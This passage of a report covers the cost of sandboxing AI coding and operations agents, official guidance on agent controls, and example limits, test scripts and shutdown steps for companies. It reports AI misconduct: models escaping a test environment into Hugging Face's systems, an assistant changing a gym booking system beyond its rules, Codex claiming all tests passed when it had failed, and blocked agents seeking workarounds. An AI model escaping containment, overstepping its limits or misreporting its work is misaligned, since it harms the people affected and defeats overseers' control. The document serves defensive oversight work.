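| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $24.60 | $30.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13.28 | $15.41 |
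| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $113.89 | $138.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123.44 | $164.23 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316.44 | $375.30 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215.26 | $290.11 |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $24.93 | $36.62 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30.12 | $39.40 |
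| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $19.82 | $26.63 |
| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19.34 | $26.26 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46.20 | $123.49 |

Across the twelve combinations, success rates were 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points lower under the full policy than in the open setup, and costs were 16.0% to 167.3% higher, with a median increase of about 32%. The 167.3% increase is an outlier from Grok 4.5, which also had the smallest drop in success rate. Costs rose by 47% or less for the other eleven combinations.

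A company that chooses a model from tests without restrictions could therefore choose badly. In those tests, Sol and Grok 4.5 cost almost the same. Under the full policy, they completed about the same share of tasks, but Grok cost twice as much. The harness also affects the results, as Grok 4.5 lost 13.9 points in Codex instead of 7.1.

### Tasks that the policy ruled out

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the full policy. Six required the agent to write to a folder that the policy had made read-only, for example to install a program in a system folder. The seventh needed a file available only from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets and was not on the allowlist. Without these seven tasks, the drop in success rate ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

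A company can often avoid this kind of failure by changing the instruction. If a task says to install a tool for the whole machine, the team can ask the agent to install it in the project folder instead.

For the remaining 82 tasks, the researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the full policy, without an agent. The solutions still worked for 50 tasks. On those, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%, and their costs rose by about 14% on average. For the other 32 tasks, the researchers had to write new solutions that obeyed the policy. On those, the agents' success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was about 2.6 times as high.

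Before a company restricts its agents, it can therefore do a simple check by running the project's normal build and tests inside the sandbox without an agent. If they pass, the limits will probably have little effect on completed work or spending for that project. If they fail, a person can fix the cause once, so the agent doesn't have to look for a workaround on every task.

### How blocked agents failed

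The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished in time with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

To find the source of the extra cost, the researchers ran Luna 100 times under the full policy on each of two tasks and read all 200 records. They attributed almost all the extra cost to workarounds. When an installation failed, the agent built the tools from source code or looked for substitute data. On one task, which involved compiling a C compiler, the success rate stayed at about 84% but the median cost nearly tripled. On the other, which involved training an image classifier, the median cost also tripled and the success rate fell from 90% to 29%. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

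Network refusals produced the most repetition. Runs with at least one refusal from the proxy averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 for runs with at least one refusal over privileges. In one run, the agent's commands went back to the same blocked destination 86 times. Some of these retries were automatic, because package installers retry by default. Listing the permitted package sources in the agent's rules file might avoid some of this waste, though Boundary-Bench did not test that. A spending limit on each task would cap the waste.

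Some wrong solutions were nearly right. In a statistics task, the agents usually computed the correct answer but installed the software where no other program could find it. In a company, the same mistake could produce a feature that works in the agent's session but fails on a colleague's machine.

The scoring programs for two tasks also wrongly failed agents that had built a tool in the permitted workspace, because the programs looked for it only in system locations. When the researchers corrected the check for one of these tasks, its success rate under the full policy rose from zero to 80.6%. The main results use the original checks, so they slightly overstate the losses.

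### What one row can and cannot show

GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex completed 71.9% of runs in the open setup, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under the full policy. Removing administrator rights lowered the completion rate by 15.3 points, and the rest of the policy lowered it by another 2.7. Each completed task cost about 21 cents in the open setup and 32 cents under the full policy, because the agent spent more and completed fewer runs.

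The other rows show a similar pattern. On average, the first step lowered scores by about 12 points and the second by about two. Four of the twelve combinations did slightly better under the full policy than with only administrator rights removed. These results suggest, but don't establish, that a company whose agents already run as ordinary users can add an allowlist with almost no further loss.

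That may be true, but this design can't show how much of the 2.7 points is due to the allowlist, because the second step changed the network, the file system and the remaining privileges together. The order of the steps also matters. Among the 32 tasks whose original solution failed, network limits alone were responsible in 6, file or privilege limits alone in 15, and both kinds in 11. In those 11, losing administrator rights could break the solution before the allowlist was added, so the network limit appears to account for a smaller share of the failures than it would have if it had come first. An ordinary user also can't write to most system folders, so the first step already included much of the file restriction.

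The 2.7-point difference could also be due to chance, because it is smaller than the standard deviation across the three repetitions, which was 3.7 points for Luna without administrator rights. The study gives no confidence intervals for success rates. The 15.3-point drop is too large to dismiss in the same way. A better test would add only the allowlist to an otherwise open setup and repeat each task many more times. The software is public, so another group could do this.

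### How the tasks differ from company work

Many Terminal-Bench tasks are unlike ordinary work at a retailer. They include installing Windows 3.11 in an emulator, recovering an archive's password and building a Git server from scratch. The agent often starts without the tools it needs, and the policy makes them difficult to install. A company's machines usually have the tools already.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) classified 7,581 pull requests written by Copilot's cloud agent. Bug fixes made up 40.0%, new features 33.1% and documentation changes 13.6%. Changes to the build system and to automated build scripts were about 1% each. Documentation changes seldom require a new compiler, so Boundary-Bench probably overstates how much the same limits would hinder routine work.

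But these pull requests came from public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Private company code may depend on things neither study covers, such as an internal package server or a shared test database, which someone would have to add to the allowlist.

Companies also have people who can help an agent. In 42% of Copilot's pull requests, a developer sent the agent back to do more work at least once. An agent at a company can ask someone for a missing domain, which a benchmark agent can't do. Asking should save some tasks that would otherwise fail, but it takes somebody's time.

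Four employees of Accomplish AI wrote Boundary-Bench, and the company paid for the tests. They published the software and the corrected checks, which makes the results easier to verify. Boundary-Bench measured only what the restrictions cost, not whether they would stop an attack.

### Staff time

No published study seems to measure how many hours a company spends maintaining an allowlist, or how many installations fail because a host is missing from it. OpenAI warns only that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error." The INNOQ developer doesn't say how long the proxy and firewall took to set up, and one developer's short list covers fewer projects than a company's would.

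Prasakis's informal survey, the nearest thing to a count of these problems, included 33 current or former users of isolated environments. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Among the 35 people who had never tried isolation, nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

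Prasakis built a sandbox to address these complaints, and it relaxes some restrictions for convenience. It has a switch that blocks all network access except to Claude's own service, but it can't yet allow particular sites. A developer whose project has to download from npm must therefore give the sandbox access to the whole internet.

Faults in a sandbox can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists problems that users reported to OpenAI. In one, Codex's sandbox blocked access to the graphics processor, and people who needed it for machine learning turned off all the sandbox's protections. In another, Codex crashed on Linux systems that lacked Landlock, and users again disabled the sandbox. These are individual complaints, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since, but they show how one incompatible tool can lead a developer to work without a sandbox. If an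 administrator has locked the settings, the developer can't do the work, so a company that locks them should offer an alternative, such as a separate machine with a graphics processor and no valuable credentials.

Staff time could easily cost more than the extra model use. At Luna's prices, 100 tasks would cost about $2.40 more under the full policy than in the open setup. If 18 more of them failed, as in the benchmark, and a developer at $60 an hour spent half an hour on each, the developer's time would cost $540. One hour a month spent on the allowlist would cost as much as the extra model use for about 2,500 tasks. With Grok 4.5, the extra model use would cost about $87 per 100 tasks. Companies that pay by subscription might not pay more, but their developers would reach the plan's limits sooner. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% already reported hitting a usage limit before finishing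 a task.

Working without technical limits also has drawbacks. With the rules file that Dhuri tested, Codex scored lower, and in 11 of 36 steps it reported that all tests had passed when it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. Watching an agent also takes effort. In Wu and colleagues' study, 63% of respondents rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

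Isolation can remove some of that work, since Anthropic's sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. But a virtual machine may create new work for a security team that can no longer see inside it. The activity developers most often found demanding was reviewing code they hadn't written, and they have to do that wherever the agent runs.

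## Is there guidance an ordinary company can follow in proportion to its risk?

No single document matches limits to levels of risk for an ordinary company, but several have useful parts. The UK's NCSC has a scale for network access, and NVIDIA has a short list of controls that a small firm can mostly set up with existing tools. A company still has to judge how much harm its agents could do.

### Does ordinary coding count as low-risk?

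The guidance with the widest official backing is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for Australia's cyber security, wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. For repetitive work, they suggest also considering alternatives, including dropping a process that adds little value.

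They don't say whether ordinary coding qualifies. Their example agents approve purchases, sort support tickets and install software patches, but none writes code.

It is easier to tell whether an agent's access is low-risk than whether its task is. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job but left a powerful token within reach. If the retailer's agent upgrades a library in a sandbox without production credentials, and a person reviews the result, the most likely bad outcome is a broken branch and a few wasted hours. That upgrade is low-risk, but it would not be if the agent could reach the developer's cloud keys.

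The word "non-sensitive" is a bigger problem, because source code is confidential at most software firms and the agent sends whatever it reads to the model's vendor. Taken literally, the rule would keep coding agents away from nearly all private code.

However, the agencies seem to expect agents to take on riskier work. They recommend extra approval for "high stakes actions" and conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised starting with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". The NCSC's summary of the joint guidance, reprinted by New Business, keeps the stricter wording that organisations should use agents "only for low-risk tasks".

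A workable reading is that a company may use agents on private code once it has accepted the vendor's access to that code and made sure the agent can't reach production keys or customer data. An ops agent that can change production does not meet this rule at first. A company that uses one anyway should record who accepted the risk.

### What the six agencies ask of a company that buys agents

The agencies label each group of practices by audience. The groups on designing and developing agents are mainly for the firms that build them, though buyers can use these practices to compare products. The groups on deploying and operating agents also apply to buyers and contain about 60 practices, which are not ranked by importance.

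Some of the 60 recommendations suit any company, such as isolating agents to limit the damage and denying them write access to logs. Others would be too much for a small firm to implement. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged request, and several independent monitoring systems that check each other. The document does not specify which recommendations a forty-person firm should implement first.

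The guidance's closest thing to a risk scale is its advice to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The agencies set no thresholds, but they give three examples of actions that need a person's approval: system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records. They add that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

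It makes more sense for a person to approve each new destination before it goes on the allowlist than to approve every outbound connection. A single package installation can open dozens of connections, so approving each one would soon lead to approval fatigue.

### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published its own advice as a blog post on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. It is working on formal guidance to replace the post. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the advice covers small and medium organisations as well as large ones. Turner reports that it is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. A firm that only installs a coding tool is barely part of that audience, but it starts building such an environment when it sets up a sandbox or a proxy.

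The NCSC wants a company to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing controls. It distinguishes three arrangements: a person approves each action beforehand, a person watches and can intervene, or nobody reviews the agent's work. Higher-risk uses should have human oversight as well as technical limits.

A coding agent can be under more than one of these arrangements at once. In Claude Code's auto mode, nobody approves most commands, but a developer may still read every pull request before merging it. A company should therefore choose the oversight for each stage separately.

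#### Does every agent need a sandbox?

Press accounts disagree on whether the NCSC advises sandboxing every agent. Turner writes that agents should "always" operate in sandboxed environments, and Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, also says the advice covers every agent. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* limits the recommendation to "higher-risk deployments". SC Magazine UK repeats the narrower version but credits Infosecurity Magazine for it, so it isn't independent support.

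The two versions may describe different parts of the same advice. Infosecurity Magazine refers to "robust" sandboxes, and Turner reports a stricter recommendation to do particularly high-risk work in a disconnected environment, with the tools and information downloaded beforehand. The NCSC probably wants some sandbox for every agent and a stronger one as the risk rises. A company loses little by assuming this, because the main coding tools either include a basic sandbox or can run inside one.

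#### The four network levels

Heaton, who works for a small advisory firm in Sheffield, sets out the NCSC's levels for network access. The examples in the last column are inferences from how the tools work and do not come from the NCSC.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Cursor's cloud agent by default |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The INNOQ developer's list of 12 hosts |
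| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Vercel's sandbox once its downloads finish |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running in the sandbox | A model on a disconnected company machine |

The NCSC's default is to deny everything and then allow what the task requires. If an allowlist can't give enough control, the company can use a proxy that parses requests to the service and holds unusual ones for a person to approve.

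Heaton calls knowing an agent's level "a one-question health check". It is a good question to ask a vendor, but the answer can mislead in at least three ways:

- **Different routes can have different levels.** Claude Code's sandboxed commands might be at level 2 while a tool server on the same laptop can reach the whole internet. The company should record the least restricted route.
- **Level 2 is very broad.** It covers both a list of 12 hosts and one that admits every address under `amazonaws.com`.
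- **Level 3 can still leak.** It has to leave the model's own service open, which was the route out in the Cowork case.

For the same reason, Heaton goes too far in saying that level 2 "closes the leak route" for an agent that can only read.

Most ordinary companies will want level 2 for work that downloads packages and level 3 for everything else. Level 4 would require a company to run a model on its own hardware. Few would need that for software development, though it might suit a firm that examines hostile code.

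#### Levels for compute isolation

The NCSC has a similar scale for the machine an agent runs on. At the bottom, the agent runs alongside other work with no isolation, as Claude Code does on a laptop with its sandbox off. At the top, it runs on dedicated hardware. The operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines that ordinary companies use fall in between.

Dedicated hardware sounds extravagant, but a spare laptop with no valuable credentials would come close to it.

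The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the agent, its supporting systems and the service that runs the model should be separate where possible. If a company uses a vendor's model, the service that runs it is already separate.

#### Cheaper parts of the advice

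Some of the NCSC's recommendations require few resources. Turner says a company may want to run its first experiments during office hours, when people are there to notice a problem, and allow overnight or weekend work once the controls have proved effective. The company should also write down what the agent may do, what it must never do and when it should stop and ask. In a long session, the harness may compress earlier text and lose an important instruction, so critical instructions may need repeating.

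Logging takes more effort. The NCSC wants both the agent's transcript and the sandbox's records, such as proxy logs, and prefers logs that nobody can alter. It also encourages companies to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace. A small firm could do this by sending that traffic through one internet address that leads back to the company. If the agents caused trouble for another business, as at Primcloud, that business could then contact the company.

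The only rule in the accounts by Turner and Heaton for matching a level to a risk is disconnection for the most dangerous work. The NCSC lets the company decide based on its appetite for risk.

### Advice labelled for smaller firms

The Australian Signals Directorate marks some of its advice as written for small and medium businesses. Its July notice makes eight recommendations, including minimum permissions, isolation and human approval of high-impact actions. A small firm could follow most of them. But the list also includes regular red teaming, and the directorate gives no simpler alternative for a firm that can't afford it.

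An unusual event prompted the notice. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, the models escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate stresses that OpenAI had deliberately left off safeguards that normally apply. The advice is still sensible for a small business, but the incident is weak evidence of how that business's own agents are likely to fail.

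An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) concerns an incident, reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The directorate tells individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, and tells firms that develop software to use security practices "appropriate to their size and risk profile". It does not define what is appropriate for each size.

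Other small-business guidance is less relevant to coding agents. January guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate centres on cloud AI services such as Claude and Microsoft Copilot. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Smarter Automation, Safer Outcomes* (2026) covers agents, but presents them as a way to automate work without writing custom code. It aims to help firms set up basic governance controls, which are useful for an office assistant but don't specify what a shell command may reach.

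New Zealand's NCSC has guidance closer to software work. It advises firms to limit what an AI can do and access when they use it to search their own code for flaws, so that they don't accidentally leak information or disrupt their systems.

### NVIDIA's list and OWASP's framework

NVIDIA's three mandatory controls (egress limits, no writes outside the project and no changes to the agent's configuration) are the clearest starting point for a coding agent. An administrator can switch them on, and both Claude Code and Codex can do most of what is needed to enforce them.

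NVIDIA's recommended controls take more effort. They include limiting what the agent can read, running it in a sandbox with its own kernel, keeping secrets hidden from it, and having a process to stop old code and keys from building up. Docker's sandbox can provide the separate kernel and hide secrets for common services, so both controls are feasible for a small firm.

NVIDIA also recommends that the user approve each exception to the isolation rules separately. It says that one approval covering later requests "is not an adequate control", which rules out the "don't ask again" button. The reasoning is sound, but more prompts would worsen approval fatigue. A company could follow this recommendation with fewer prompts by refusing exceptions during a task and having a colleague change the allowlist afterwards.

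The list ranks controls by importance but does not adjust them to the agent's job. It also leaves out the risk that the agent's output is wrong or manipulated, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. A company that follows the whole list still has to review the agent's code.

OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software risks, has also introduced an Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework, and Infosecurity Magazine refers its readers to it. Maturity frameworks generally grade an organisation's practices over time, which can help a security manager argue for a budget. But a company choosing its first limits has a narrower decision to make, such as which hosts one agent may contact.

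### Guidance for testing dangerous capabilities

Organisations that test how well AI can hack need much stronger containment than a retailer does. The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* for these organisations in November 2026. It concentrates on tests in which the agent has tools, credentials or network access, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards to see its full ability. It explicitly excludes production environments.

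It nevertheless lists small and medium businesses among its audiences, so a small firm could easily mistake it for advice about everyday agents. Two of its recommendations are still worth adopting: testing the emergency shutdown and using credentials that someone can revoke quickly.

akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, draws the same line from an engineer's point of view. Off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but testing an agent's hacking ability takes a whole collection of security systems, preferably built in-house. akingscote's preferred design combines several layers of isolation with live analysis of millions of signals. Nobody should expect a firm without a security engineer to run that.

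### How the guidance compares

The four columns after the first contain judgments about whether each source adjusts its advice to risk, gives settings a company can apply, suits a small firm, and helps a company check that its limits work.

| Guidance | Adjusts to risk | Concrete settings | Suits a small firm | Way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies, May 2026 | By impact, likelihood and reversibility, without thresholds | Few | Partly, but it must choose among about 60 practices | Try to bypass the safeguards, with no procedure |
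| NCSC, August 2026 | By autonomy and possible harm | Network and compute levels | Mostly | Validate the configuration regularly |
| Australian notices, July and August 2026 | Start with lower-risk uses | None | Mostly, apart from regular red teaming | Red teaming and security assessments |
| NVIDIA | No, though it ranks the controls | Yes | The mandatory controls, yes | None among the controls |

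Of these sources, the NCSC gives the best guidance on risk and NVIDIA gives the best guidance on settings. None of them offers a small firm a short test with expected results.

Company size is also a poor measure of risk. A 20-person firm with production keys on every laptop could lose more to an agent than a 400-person company whose agent can only read server metrics. The two cases below are therefore based on what the agent can reach. The label "Inference" marks a choice that goes beyond the published guidance.

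### A 20-person software firm

Suppose 12 of the firm's 20 staff write code on Macs, using Claude Code or Codex, and nobody works on security full-time. The product runs in a cloud account and holds customer data. The firm could begin with these limits, roughly in this order:

| Limit | Basis |
|---|---|
| Keep a copy of the code and customer data in an account that no laptop credential can change | Inference, from the deletions on record |
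| Remove production credentials from developers' laptops | Minimum permissions, in all the official advice; complete removal is an inference |
| Turn on the coding tool's sandbox, and make Claude Code refuse to start without it | Sandbox from the NCSC; refusal to start is an inference |
| Allow connections only to the package registries the product uses | NCSC level 2 and NVIDIA; leaving out the code host is an inference |
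| Block writes outside the project and changes to the agent's configuration | NVIDIA, mandatory |
| Permit only approved tool servers, at fixed versions | Six agencies |
| Have the developer upload the agent's changes, and a second person merge them | Inference, from the agencies' advice on human approval |
| Allow unattended work only in office hours for the first month | NCSC; one month is an inference |

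Leaving the code host off the list simplifies the rest. The agent edits files and runs tests, and the developer commits the changes and opens the pull request. The agent then needs no GitHub token, so the firm doesn't have to create and manage a dozen extra accounts to give each agent its own identity. The firm also doesn't need a decrypting proxy to stop uploads to a stranger's repository. This adds a minute or so of the developer's time per task.

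The firm should also choose one or two coding tools and set these limits in each. It can leave virtual machines, credential injection and live monitoring until an agent needs a secret or starts working overnight. That order is also an inference.

#### Testing the laptops

To check the limits, someone creates a worthless file called `dummy-key` in the folder for SSH keys and saves this script in the project:

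```sh
try() {
  label=$1; shift
  if "$@" >/dev/null 2>&1
  then echo "open     $label"
  else echo "blocked  $label"
  fi
}
try "package registry"        curl -f -m 10 https://registry.npmjs.org/
try "unlisted site"           curl -f -m 10 https://example.com/
try "unlisted site, no proxy" curl -f -m 10 --noproxy '*' https://example.com/
try "dummy key"               cat "$HOME/.ssh/dummy-key"
try "write outside project"   touch "$HOME/limit-test"
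```

The developer first runs the test in an ordinary terminal, where all five lines should read "open". Then the developer asks the agent to run it, and only the package registry's line should still read "open". The first run checks that the sites are up, because a site that is down would look blocked even if the sandbox were off.

The script tests only shell commands. The developer should also ask the agent to open the dummy key with its file tool and fetch an unlisted page with its web tool, and should check what each approved tool server can reach. If the agent declines on its own judgement, the technical limit has not been tested, so the developer needs to see the tool block the attempt. The firm could repeat the test once a month and after every update to the coding tool.

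This procedure is an inference, but it gives a small firm a way to do the regular validation that the NCSC recommends.

#### Stopping an agent on a laptop

Closing the agent's window may leave programs it started still running. The NCSC advises being able to cut the connection to the model as well as the agent's network access, and on a laptop a developer can do both at once by going offline. The rest of this order is an inference:

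1. Turn off Wi-Fi and unplug any network cable.
2. End the agent's session and any programs it started. If that is unclear, shut the laptop down.
3. Phone the person responsible for agents, or a named deputy.
4. From another machine, revoke every credential the agent could have read, starting with any that reach customer data.
5. Check the code host and cloud account for recent changes.
6. Keep the agent's transcript, and have a person inspect the damage before anyone asks an agent to repair it.

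Going offline won't stop a session on a vendor's cloud machine, so developers who use cloud sessions need to know how to end them from the vendor's website. The firm should practise the procedure once with a harmless task. Developers will hesitate to stop an agent if they think they might be blamed for a false alarm, so the practice run is a good time to tell them they won't be.

### A 400-person company with an ops agent in production

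Suppose the company runs an online booking service. Its agent investigates faults and can restart servers or roll the service back to an earlier release. Engineers are on call day and night, and a small team handles security.

On a strict reading, the six agencies' rule excludes this agent, because production is neither low-risk nor free of sensitive data. If the company decides that faster repairs justify the risk, a named executive should accept it in writing. The agencies recommend defining who owns such risks, but requiring an executive's written acceptance is an inference.

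#### Deciding what the agent may do

The company can apply the agencies' advice on impact and reversibility by sorting the agent's actions into groups:

| Action | Who decides | Agent's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Read measurements and logs, with customer details masked | The agent, at any hour | Permanent read-only role |
| Restart one server, or return to the previous release | The on-call engineer approves each request | A separate role for 30 minutes |
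| Change network rules or customer records | A person makes the change after a colleague reviews it | None |
| Delete a database, backup or log | A person, without the agent | None |

The split between a reading role and an acting role comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who suggest roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". They also recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions. The 30-minute limit and the choice of who decides in each row are inferences. The last two rows are stricter than the agencies' advice, which lets an agent take such actions once a person has approved them.

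An approved action can still go wrong. For example, an earlier release may not work with a database that has since changed, so the engineer should see a dry run, or at least a list of database changes, before approving a rollback.

#### Where the agent runs

The agent should run in its own virtual machine on its own network segment. It needs to reach the monitoring system, the relevant cloud interfaces and its model, which puts it at NCSC level 2. It does not need the office network, payroll or the general internet. The agent's cloud role can do far more damage than an escape from the virtual machine, so dedicated hardware seems excessive here, although this is an inference.

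The company should send the agent's logs to an account the agent can't write to, as the six agencies advise, and keep backups in another account that the agent's roles can't access. Masking customer details in the logs protects privacy but won't remove hidden instructions a customer has typed, which is another reason to keep the allowlist short.

The NCSC's advice to begin in office hours is awkward for an ops agent, which a company may want most at night. One compromise, again an inference, is to let the agent diagnose problems at night from the start but make repairs only in office hours for the first few months. The company could then decide whether to allow night-time repairs based on how often engineers had to reject or reverse the agent's proposals during the day.

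#### Testing the agent's limits

The security team can run the following tests from the agent's virtual machine, using the agent's roles. None of them relies on the model's cooperation. The tests are inferred from the advice to validate controls and try to bypass them.

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Delete an empty test database in the production account | Refused |
| Delete a test backup | Refused |
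| Overwrite a test entry in the log archive | Refused |
| Connect to the payroll server | No connection |
| Connect to an unlisted website | Refused by the proxy |
| Restart a spare server without approval | Refused |
| Restart it during the approved 30 minutes | Works |
| Restart it after the 30 minutes have passed | Refused |

Each test object has to be worthless, because if a limit is missing, the test will delete or overwrite it. The team should run the tests before launch, after any change to the agent's roles or network, and at least every three months. Checking that the permitted restart works is as important as checking that forbidden actions are refused. If the restart fails during a real fault, engineers may give the agent a broader role and forget to revoke it.

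A separate exercise can test the people who approve the agent's actions. The team breaks something in staging and has the agent propose an unsuitable fix, such as restarting the wrong server. If the on-call engineer approves it without looking, the approval step adds little protection, and the company should give reviewers more information or ask them for fewer approvals.

#### Stopping an agent in production

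Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager. The first step below follows the NCSC's advice, and the rest of the order is an inference:

1. Block all traffic from the agent's network segment, including traffic to the model.
2. Stop the service that grants temporary rights, so that it approves nothing more.
3. Disable both of the agent's roles and revoke their current tokens.
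4. Look for work that is still running in the cloud, such as a queued restart or release, and cancel it or let it finish.
5. Have an engineer take over the original fault.
6. Save the logs and the virtual machine's disk for the investigation.

Blocking the agent's network access comes first because its existing tokens may still work after its roles are removed. The block keeps the agent from using them, but someone who has copied a token to another machine could still use it.

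The fourth step is easy to forget. Once a cloud provider accepts a request, it carries it out even if the agent that sent it has stopped. Stopping a release halfway can also leave some servers on the new version and others on the old, so the engineer may do less harm by letting it finish and then reversing it.

The team can rehearse all of this in staging and record how long it takes. Even a well-practiced team would probably be too slow to stop a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. The stop procedure is for faults that unfold over minutes or hours, and the team has to prevent faster ones by denying the agent permission to delete.
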